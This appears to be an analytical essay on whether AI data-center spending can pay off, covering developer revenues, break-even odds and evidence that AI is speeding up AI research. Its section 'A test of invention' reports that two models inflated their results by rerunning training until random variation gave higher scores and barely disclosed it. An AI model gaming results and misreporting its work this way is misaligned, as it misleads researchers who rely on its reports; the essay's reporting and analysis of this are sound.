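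The $170 billion has to come from gross profit, which here means what customers pay minus the cost of running the service, before any charge for the assets. If 60 cents of each dollar is left after running costs, customers have to pay about $283 billion a year. The return, the asset life and the margin are all assumptions, and not all of the $740 billion is for AI.

| Asset life | Yearly charge | Revenue at a 40% margin | At 50% | At 60% | At 75% |
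|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $233 billion | $584 billion | $467 billion | $389 billion | $311 billion |
| 6 years | $170 billion | $425 billion | $340 billion | $283 billion | $227 billion |
| 10 years | $120 billion | $301 billion | $241 billion | $201 billion | $161 billion |

The asset life depends mainly on the chips. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data center's cost. If the rest of the site lasts 20 years, the annual charge is $204 billion when the equipment lasts four years and $153 billion when it lasts six. Newer chips may make a chip too expensive to run long before it stops working.

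A 60% margin may be slightly generous. Anthropic's compute costs rose to 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. On Epoch AI's figures for a typical one-gigawatt site, running costs would take about 9% of the rent, and the rest could pay for the site. About 53 cents of each dollar that Anthropic's customers spend would then go toward the assets, and the required revenue would be about $320 billion. (AI developers' published gross margins don't belong in this formula, because developers that rent their computing have already subtracted the rent.)

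The $283 billion a year pays only for what the companies buy in 2026. On the same assumptions, their $410 billion of spending in 2025 requires another $157 billion a year. If they kept spending $740 billion every year, by the sixth year they would be paying for six years of purchases at once and would need about $1.7 trillion of revenue that year.

Published estimates differ partly because they measure different things. In 2024, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia took Nvidia's yearly chip sales, doubled them to cover the rest of the data center, and doubled them again to leave the buyers a 50% margin. The result, $600 billion, is the total revenue needed to pay back one year's spending without any return. Analysts at J.P. Morgan estimated in 2025 that a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would require about $650 billion in annual revenue. If the assets last six years and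 the margin is 60%, that revenue would earn a 10% return on about $1.7 trillion of assets, a little over two years of spending at the 2026 rate.

Actual revenue is much lower at the two largest independent developers. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and OpenAI took in $10 billion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). At that rate, they would together take in about $108 billion a year. This comparison overstates the shortfall, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also use the new computing for search, advertising, their own software and other cloud customers.

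### What a year of progress is worth

In Merali's trial with office workers, a year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Suppose a worker uses AI for 10 hours of work a week, 48 weeks a year, and an hour of her time is worth $50. A year of progress then saves her about 38 hours a year, worth about $1,900. If 100 million people work this way, the total is about $190 billion a year.

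Every number in this calculation is an assumption, including the 8%, which may be too high. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Assumption | Value of one year's progress, per year |
|---|---|
| Base case | $192 billion |
| 1.5 hours of use a week | $29 billion |
| 20 hours of use a week | $384 billion |
| 20 million workers | $38 billion |
| 0.5% less time (low end of the trial's range) | $12 billion |
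| 15% less time (high end) | $360 billion |
| Half of the saved time goes to waste | $96 billion |

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported the 1.5-hour figure for themselves. Heavy users of coding agents may well exceed 20 hours, but they number far fewer than 100 million.

Users go on saving this time in later years. Six years of savings at $192 billion a year are worth about $840 billion today, discounted at 10% a year. That is more than the entire $740 billion, and it comes from one year's improvement on tasks that models could already help with. So incremental gains could justify the spending for society even without making models useful for new tasks. At 1.5 hours a week, though, six years of savings are worth only about $125 billion.

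### What sellers can keep

The builders earn only the part of this value that they can charge for, and rough figures suggest that part is small. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI was worth about $97 billion more to Americans in 2024 than they paid for it. OpenAI's revenue that year was $3.7 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and Anthropic's was $386 million, according to Parekh's *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (2026). The two companies' combined worldwide revenue was about 4% of the total value. The builders' true share could be several times higher, since other companies sold AI too.

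A year's progress is worth $192 billion a year. Sellers would gain about $8 billion a year if they kept 4% of that value, or $38 billion if they kept 20%. Even all of it would not cover the $283 billion in revenue that the 2026 spending requires. After six years of progress, workers would save 39% of their AI-assisted time, worth about $945 billion a year. But if spending had continued at the 2026 rate, the required revenue would by then be $1.7 trillion.

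On these assumptions, faster work on existing tasks can't pay for the whole build-out. But it doesn't have to, because customers would want much of this computing even if models stopped improving. Improvement has to repay only the cost of making better models and any extra cost of running them. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) cites leaked documents that suggest OpenAI's training costs are roughly $10 billion. A developer that served a quarter of the 100 million workers and kept a fifth of the value would take in about $9.6 billion a year, close to that sum. Much of the disagreement about incremental gains is therefore about which costs they should cover.

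The developer also has to keep that revenue coming in long enough to recover its investment. If a model cost $10 billion and earned an extra $1 billion of gross profit a month at launch, it would earn an extra $12 billion by holding its lead for a year. On OpenRouter, however, a frontier model's share of revenue typically halves within 12 weeks. If the extra profit fell at that rate, it would total only about $4 billion, however long the model stayed on sale.

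So far, fast market growth has made up for most of this decline, and the median model's revenue on OpenRouter fell by only 8% in a year. A similar decline in the example would leave the developer with more than $11 billion in the first year. A short lead can therefore pay for itself while the market grows many times larger each year, but probably not once growth slows.

Followers can catch up because they pay less than the leader did. Raffel cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took $10 billion of computing would cost about $3.5 billion a year later and $1.25 billion after two years, even if chips got no cheaper.

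Open models make it even harder for AI developers to charge more for a better model. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives the example of Cursor, a coding company that built its Composer 2.5 model on an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and can use it for work that might otherwise have gone to Claude. Sacra also describes companies that buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which is better at a task. These customers value a better model, but they move their spending when a competitor releases the next one.

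### Rising costs and models that are good enough

Each step up in capability has historically needed much more computing than the last. CSET's older estimates for AI-written programs show how quickly the cost of further gains can rise. A ten-point rise in the success rate saves an analyst six minutes on an hour-long task, worth $5 at $50 an hour.

| Computing budget | Success rate | Extra cost | Hour-long tasks needed to repay it |
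|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $100 million | 65% to 75% | $90 million | 18 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 75% to 80% | $900 million | 360 million |
| $1 billion to $1 trillion | 80% to 90% | $999 billion | 200 billion |

The last step costs over 500 times as much per point as the one before it. But if 100 million workers each gave the model ten such tasks a week, it would do about 48 billion tasks a year. The value of the time saved would cover the earlier step's $900 million cost within three days and the last step's $999 billion cost in a little over four years. Steeply diminishing returns therefore don't settle whether the investment is justified, because millions of people can use the same model. However, this calculation counts value to users, and a developer that kept 20% of it would need more than 20 years to recover the trillion dollars.

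CSET also saw signs that diminishing returns were already slowing the growth of the largest models. Spending has since risen steeply. Raffel cites an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model grows about fivefold each year, and asks when the improvement will stop being worth the expense.

Raffel compares AI with aircraft. By the 1960s, planes had been getting faster for decades, and Boeing's main project was a supersonic airliner. But the slower 747 became the template for modern airliners, because halving the flight time across the Atlantic was not worth the extra cost, inconvenience and noise. Raffel suspects that many uses of AI have reached a similar point, since finding a taco recipe doesn't require a model that can solve open problems in mathematics.

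Raffel also retells a story from Simon Willison, who asked Fable to fix a small display bug. The model built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, then fixed the bug with two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better. CSET likewise found that developers who could download free models preferred medium-sized ones, even when the same provider offered a larger, more powerful one.

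The aircraft comparison works best for tasks that models already do well. Arena's voters barely distinguish between recent models in everyday chat, which supports Raffel's argument for such tasks. But a small saving on each use can be worth far more to a programmer, who may use a model all day, than to most passengers, who cross the Atlantic a few times a year at most. Success rates on whole freelance projects were also still below 20% in the summer of 2026, so models aren't yet good enough for plenty of work.

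### What the developers earn

Anthropic's accounts became public when it filed an S-1, the document an American company submits before selling shares to the public. The November 2 amendment covers the first nine months of 2026.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure cost per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about $0.72 | −$1.7 billion |
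| Second | $11.6 billion | $0.48 | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $0.58 | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, according to Parekh. The drop to 48 cents in 15 months is good evidence that frontier models can earn more than they cost to run. The third-quarter loss came mainly from $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which cost much more than long-term contracts, and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that, excluding stock-based pay and the donations, the company made an adjusted profit of 15% of revenue.

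The company also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter. Sacra's breakdown shows that $21.9 billion of it came from non-cash changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) wrongly attributes the loss largely to computing costs.

OpenAI's position is much weaker. Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to more than $10.9 billion in the third, although revenue rose by around 50%, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. In 2025 it spent $34 billion against revenue of $13.1 billion, according to Zitron (2026) in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which puts the year's loss at around $38.5 billion. Spending exceeded revenue by about $21 billion, so the rest of the loss must have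 come from other items in the accounts.

OpenAI expects its cash losses to continue, totaling about $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, according to internal projections reported by the Financial Times and cited in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026). The "gap" in the title is the difference between OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion and the higher figures reported earlier, also described in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). Blake attributes the gap to the method of counting rather than to lost sales.

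Anthropic's revenue figures also need careful reading. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when customers buy Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the provider's share as a cost. This makes its revenue look larger compared with that of a company that counts only its own share, but doesn't change its profit.

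Anthropic's largest risk is its purchase commitments, which total about $895 billion, almost all for computing. Sacra estimates that about $448 billion of this falls before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. The rest of the $448 billion averages about $116 billion a year. If compute stays at 58% of revenue, Anthropic will need about $200 billion of revenue a year to support that spending, roughly three times its third-quarter rate.

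Anthropic has committed to spend much more than its customers have committed to pay it. Tully calculates that it can't cancel about 70%, by value, of its seven main infrastructure deals, which total $630 billion. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Those customers are free to leave whenever they like, according to the headline of Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

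Anthropic has time to adjust. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about two years of commitments at the coming year's level, even with no revenue. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. OpenAI has less room to adjust. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI has cut its fundraising target to $20 billion and has $750 billion of computing commitments through 2030.

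Some customers are already resisting their AI bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% reported AI cost savings below 10%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% in the quarter after that survey, so customers as a whole still spent more.

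### Does each model pay for itself?

AI executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, often argue that each model earns back its own cost and that a developer reports losses only because it is already paying for a bigger one. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to make and brings in $2 billion the next year, after running costs. That year the company also spends $5 billion on its second model, so it reports a loss of $3 billion. The second model then brings in twice its cost as well, $10 billion, but the company spends $25 billion on the third, so its loss grows to $15 billion.

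In general, if each model earns m times its cost in the following year and the next model costs g times as much, the company reports a loss whenever g is greater than m. If costs grow fivefold a year, as in Raffel's figure, a model would have to earn five times its cost for the company to break even.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough test. The company spent $4.4 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2025, and the ratio Tully gives for the fourth quarter implies about $3 billion more. Its training spending that year was less than this total of about $7.4 billion, which also includes compute used to serve customers. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic made an adjusted profit of about $4.2 billion after paying for work on future models.

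If at least $3.2 billion of the $18.8 billion Anthropic spent on compute in those nine months went to future models, then sales had already repaid all of the previous year's compute bill. That share is only 17%, so repayment looks plausible. Counting stock-based pay and donations as costs raises the necessary share to 46%, which makes repayment less certain. The test probably overstates Anthropic's returns, because some models it sold in 2026 must have been partly trained that year.

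OpenAI does worse. If the roughly $10 billion in training costs that Raffel cites were for 2025, OpenAI spent another $24 billion that year, about $11 billion more than its revenue. Its existing models would then have lost money even if it had trained nothing new, unless much of that $24 billion also went to research on later models. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent roughly $21 billion in total, and more than half of that would have to be for future models for the current ones to cover their running costs. That is a demanding condition for a company that serves more than a billion weekly users, many of whom pay nothing.

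A developer may be unprofitable even if its model earns back what it cost. The argument implies that the developer could become profitable by stopping work on the next model, but if it stopped alone, its customers would move to rivals' newer models. It would have only the months before they left to make its profits.

### Revenue from better models or from wider use

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier, and much of the growth came from existing customers. Sacra puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were paying about nine times as much. If Sacra's figure covers all customers and matches the quarterly figures, existing customers account for about 70% of the growth. PitchBook (2026) had estimated net revenue retention at 140% to 170% in June.

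New customers mattered too. According to Tully, the number of companies paying more than $100,000 a year grew from 950 to 11,900, although some of the added companies were smaller customers whose bills had grown. Sacra's figures imply that these companies paid an average of about $2.2 million each over the year, while some 40 million smaller customers paid about $230 each.

Existing customers can spend more for reasons other than better models. For example, a company's bill rises ninefold if it gives Claude to three times as many employees and each employee uses it three times as much. The first change is wider use, and the second could come from a better model, practice, or agents that use more tokens per task. Even if better models explained all of the second change, they would account for only one of the two threefold increases, or half of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

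Prices are slightly more direct evidence of the effect of new models. Nolan reports that price cuts in new model versions, together with contract discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. At least in that quarter, the company was not charging more for better models. Any revenue newer models added came from extra use, or from customers who would otherwise have left.

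Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to a period when its models were weaker in practice relative to rivals'. He notes that many users disliked several versions of Opus and that GPT-6 Astra was impressive. If he is right, revenue depends heavily on who has the better model.

The quarterly figures support this only weakly. Anthropic's growth fell from 144% to 47%, but OpenAI grew by only about 50% that quarter, so Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue stayed at about 63%. If many customers had moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, that share should have fallen noticeably. The slowdown could instead be due to price cuts, the summer season, or the difficulty of more than doubling a large business twice in a row. Astra also came out late in the quarter, so the fourth-quarter figures will be a better test.

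Developers keep spending anyway because they could lose customers quickly if they stopped. Suppose Anthropic stopped improving its models while its rivals continued. If its market share then fell as fast as a typical model's does on OpenRouter, and the market stopped growing, its quarterly revenue would drop from $17 billion to about $8 billion within three months. Most of its customers probably switch more slowly than OpenRouter's, so the real loss would be smaller, but the risk alone could justify a very large training budget.

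The same spending may earn much less for the industry as a whole. Say two developers have $10 billion of revenue each, and either can spend $3 billion on a better model and take $4 billion of business from the other. If both do it, their market shares stay the same. If the better models also bring each of them $1 billion of new business, each is still $2 billion worse off. Their customers get better models, and each developer still has a reason to invest, because it would lose $4 billion of business if only the other did.

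## Is the money really a bet on what later models will do?

Faster work on existing tasks probably can't pay for the whole build-out, but defenders of the spending can reply that investors are paying for a chance at models that do whole jobs without supervision or speed up AI research itself. Owen and Bye note in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) that leading AI companies openly say they are building automated AI researchers.

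A model that can do a whole job could be worth much more than one that only speeds up tasks. When a person has to explain each task and check each result, the time this takes limits how much the model can save her. An employer that could hand the entire job to a model would compare the model's price with a salary. If a model did ten million jobs for $20,000 a year each, its developer would take in $200 billion a year, almost twice the combined annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at their latest quarterly rate.

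### The odds a bet needs

Suppose a company spends an amount C. With probability p, its models reach the hoped-for ability, and the company ends up with something worth V. Otherwise it sells its models and computing for ordinary uses, which are worth a fallback value F. With everything in today's money, the bet breaks even when

p = (C − F) / (V − F)

If the cost is $100 billion, the payoff $1 trillion and the fallback $70 billion, the company needs a 30/930, or about 3.2%, chance of the payoff to break even. The next table changes one number at a time.

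| Assumption | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Base case | 3.2% |
| Fallback worth nothing | 10% |
| Fallback worth $90 billion | 1.1% |
| Payoff of $200 billion, because the company keeps only a fifth | 23% |
| Payoff of $10 trillion | 0.3% |

Incremental gains bring in revenue in the meantime, which raises the fallback value. If that value rises from $70 billion to $90 billion, the necessary odds of a large payoff fall by about two thirds. If ordinary sales were worth the full $100 billion, the company wouldn't need a large payoff.

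Incremental gains also help the company judge its odds before it has spent everything. Suppose the true chance of the large payoff is only 2%. Spending the whole $100 billion at once would then lose about $11 billion on average. The company could instead spend $50 billion, look at the next models, and spend the rest only if they are promising. If it stops, it loses $15 billion, because the computing it has bought is still worth $35 billion. Suppose promising models appear in one case in ten, including every case in which the large payoff would follow. When they appear, the chance of the payoff is 20%, and the project as a whole makes an average profit of $156 billion. Including the nine cases in ten in which it stops, the company gains about $2 billion on average.

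This works only if the early results separate good prospects from bad ones. If equally promising models appeared half the time, only 4% of those cases would lead to the payoff, and the company would lose about $4 billion on average. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index would probably keep rising for a while whether or not later models could do whole jobs, so another two-point gain is weak evidence about the bet. Tests of whole pieces of work are more informative, but their results are mixed. The best success rate on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects has risen to about 16%, but Hong found no model that met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

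Information is also worth less to a company that can't act on it. Anthropic can't cancel most of its main infrastructure deals, so if it learned that the bet was less likely to pay off, it couldn't save much of the money it has committed to them.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A model that helps researchers build its successor could pay off even if few customers wanted it, because the successor would arrive sooner and might speed up the one after that. Researchers call this feedback loop "recursive self-improvement."

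The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

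The main public figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. A Korean summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), puts the rise in index scores at 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year since. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analyzing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

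METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders have to take this attribution largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

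The speed-up is hard to see in released models. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it becomes clear only when internal models are included. Epoch AI's record score for released models rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, about 15 points a year, close to the earlier trend. It then rose another 11.5 points in five months, nearly twice that pace, but Epoch AI changed its method, which may explain part of the jump.

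If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have raised researchers' output roughly tenfold, Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, output per researcher has to rise by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher because new ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

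Kwa's estimate for Anthropic's researchers in the second quarter was only about 2.5x, from coding agents alone. Kwa borrows a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt for turning this into a research speed-up:

research speed-up = (labor uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, a labor uplift of 2.5x gives a speed-up of about 1.7x, and doubling the speed takes an uplift of about 3.5x. Cotra's figure is tenfold, so these estimates depend heavily on the model used to make them. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x, but the programmers METR studied overestimated such gains.

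Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. But METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and an investor who hopes to sell AI that can do whole jobs needs progress on messier work too.

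### Anthropic's threshold and Google's report

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version of that document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

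At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast. Investors may also like to hear that progress is speeding up, although Anthropic's public wording in August had, if anything, played down the effect.

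By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on the model of that name, found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own work and attributed the model's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

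On November 29, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. Things may have changed since the report, as Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant something looser than the report did, since AI can help with every step of building a model without making the overall pace unusual. He made the remark in an interview and gave no figures, so it is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

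### A test of invention

Epoch AI ran a more direct test, described by Owen and Bye. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a better way to train a model. It compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. A more generous count gave 35%, but Sol's method also made training much slower. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

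Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and mentioned this in their write-ups only in passing or not at all. A researcher who used such an assistant would have to check everything it reported, which would use up much of the time it saved.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method in their training data, which would have made their task easier. Astra did best of all the models by partly rebuilding the method, but even with this advantage, neither model fully matched it.

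The test covers only one invention, which people already knew had worked. Most human research ideas fail, so a good researcher with the same budget might well have fallen short too. The result is also compatible with METR's, because AI can greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people still choose what to try. The result is stronger evidence against a bet on fully automated research than against one on faster research. Owen and Bye add that models from a year earlier would have done far worse than recent ones.

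Even if AI fully automated research, a shortage of computing might limit progress. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports what five researchers at leading AI companies thought would happen if 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee. That would multiply the labor by 900, but the researchers thought that computing for experiments would probably hold back progress. Under the formula that Kwa uses, 900 times the labor would speed up research only about 42-fold, and the formula may not hold for such an extreme case. Progress would be slower than investors might expect from the number of AI researchers, but the chips to run their experiments would be very valuable.

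### Proofs without obvious customers

Models have also begun to solve problems that generations of experts had failed to solve. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, an open problem in topology. These are clear examples of unlocked tasks, but it is hard to say who would pay for them. OpenAI's faster method for the Fourier transform has a more obvious use, because engineers use the transform constantly in audio, imaging and communications. But a method that needs fewer steps for very large inputs can be slower at the sizes people work with.

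The proofs may matter more as evidence about what later models are likely to do. If a model can settle questions like these, it is easier to believe that a later one could design a drug or a better battery. But mathematics is unusually well suited to training because a computer can check a proof. A drug has to work in patients, and the trials take years however well it is designed.

### Can a large enough payoff excuse any spending?

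With a payoff of $100 trillion, the bet in the example would break even with a 0.03% chance of success. Nobody can tell from current evidence whether the chance is 0.3% or 0.003%, so anyone who can choose the payoff can justify almost any budget.

One remedy is to ask how much a particular investment changes the odds. Suppose a company already has a 10% chance of the $1 trillion payoff, and spending another $100 billion would raise it to 11%. The extra percentage point is worth $10 billion on average. Even with $70 billion from ordinary uses, the company loses an average of $20 billion on the investment, although an 11% chance is well above the 3.2% in the table. Believing that the technology will transform the economy is therefore not enough to justify each additional data center.

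Investors can also say in advance what would make them stop. For example, they might lower their estimate if success on freelance projects stayed near 16% for two years, or if Anthropic's pace fell back to 15 points a year. Without such a condition, they can respond to each disappointing model by just postponing the expected payoff.

The payoff may also be negative for everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks that self-improvement at the pace METR's findings suggest would probably end in human extinction. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely still has to weigh that risk when asking whether the spending is good for society, and the risk doesn't appear in any estimate of a developer's profits.

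### Racing for the same prize

Like the fight for current customers, a race for a future breakthrough can make firms spend more than is good for them jointly. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth $200 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. If both spend $20 billion, each has an even chance and an expected profit of $80 billion. If one raises its spending to $50 billion, its chance rises to 71% and its expected profit to about $93 billion. The other then does best by matching it. Each again has an even chance, but its expected profit has fallen to $50 billion.

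Companies with large existing businesses have another reason to invest. Suppose that in the earlier example a rival's success would destroy $500 billion of the company's existing business, and that its own success would prevent this. Its break-even probability then falls from 3.2% to about 2.1%, because avoiding that loss is worth as much to the company as earning the same amount. For society, though, much of the $500 billion may simply be business that moves from one company to another.

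According to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, even as his company was committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computing. He was worried that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, not that companies were wasting money. Still, a company would behave this way if it preferred that everyone slow down but didn't want to slow down alone.

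A defender can answer that some of the extra spending isn't wasted, because it may lead to the breakthrough sooner and give customers better models in the meantime. In the example, the extra $60 billion achieves nothing only because the prize is fixed and arrives at the same time however much the two developers spend.

### Would the winner keep the gains?

The table's 23% is the odds the company needs if competition leaves it with a fifth of a $1 trillion payoff. That is a realistic worry, since followers can match a model within a year or two for much less than it cost. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expects fierce competition from open models to keep prices below what AI is worth to its users. Anthropic said it redacted information because it could accelerate other developers, so the company evidently thinks it could lose part of its lead if that information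 got out.

Recursive self-improvement could change this by letting a leader pull away. If one developer gained 29 points a year while its rivals gained 15, its lead would grow by 14 points a year, about as much as the whole field used to gain. There is little public sign of this so far. In November, Epoch AI rated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Rivals may be speeding up as well, or the real gaps may be between models the companies haven't released.

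### What disappointing revenue would do to forecasts

People often forecast AI progress by extending the trend in benchmark scores, which reflects rapidly growing investment as well as research. Capital spending at the four largest builders will rise by about 80% from 2025 to 2026 if they carry out their plans in full. Three more years of growth at that rate would take it to $4.3 trillion in 2029, but Alphabet, Amazon and Meta already spend more than their operations bring in.

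Revenue can pay for some of the growth, as more revenue buys more computing, which helps to make the next model. Todd calculates that frontier developers' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold yearly rate in the part of 2026 he covers. Anthropic grew 47% in the third quarter and OpenAI about 50%. Both rates work out at roughly fivefold a year, which is still extremely fast but slower than Todd's figure for 2026.

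If revenue disappoints, lenders and shareholders will probably provide less money, and computing will grow more slowly. Kwa estimates that computing has recently grown threefold a year. The next table uses the same formula as before to show how slower growth would affect research over three years, and how much more each researcher would have to produce to make up for it.

| Growth in computing per year | Effect on research after three years | Extra labor uplift needed to match threefold growth |
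|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.4x | none |
| 2x | 2.5x | 2.7x |
| 1.5x | 1.7x | 5.5x |
| No growth | 1x | 15x |

By these figures, AI assistance could offset a moderate slowdown but would struggle to offset a complete stop. The table understates the damage in one way, because developers would also have less computing power for each model's final training. But the effect would take time, because chips that companies have already bought would keep running and the largest builders have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending.

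A forecaster therefore needs a view about customers as well as research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a late-2025 essay that models were becoming more impressive faster than they were becoming useful. If that continues, scores could keep rising for a year or two on computing that companies have already ordered, even as revenue falls short of what they need to buy more. A forecast that extended the trend in scores would then be too high for later years, unless AI had become good enough at research to replace much of the missing computing.
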